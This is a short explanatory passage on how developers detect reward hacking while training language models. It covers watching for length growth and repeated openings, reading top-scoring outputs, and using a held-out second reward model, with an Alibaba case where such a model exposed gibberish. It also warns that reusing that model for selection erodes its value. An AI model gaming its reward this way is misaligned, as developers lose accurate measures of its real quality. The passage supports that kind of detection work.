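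Between these checks, the developer can watch for warning signs that are easy to spot, such as rising length or the same opening in many answers, and read some of the highest-scoring texts. A second reward model not used in training can also help, as one did at Alibaba by exposing the gibberish. But if the developer repeatedly uses it to choose which version of the model to keep, the choice will start to favour versions that it wrongly scores highly. The final comparison therefore needs new requests, and readers who had no part in the earlier choices.
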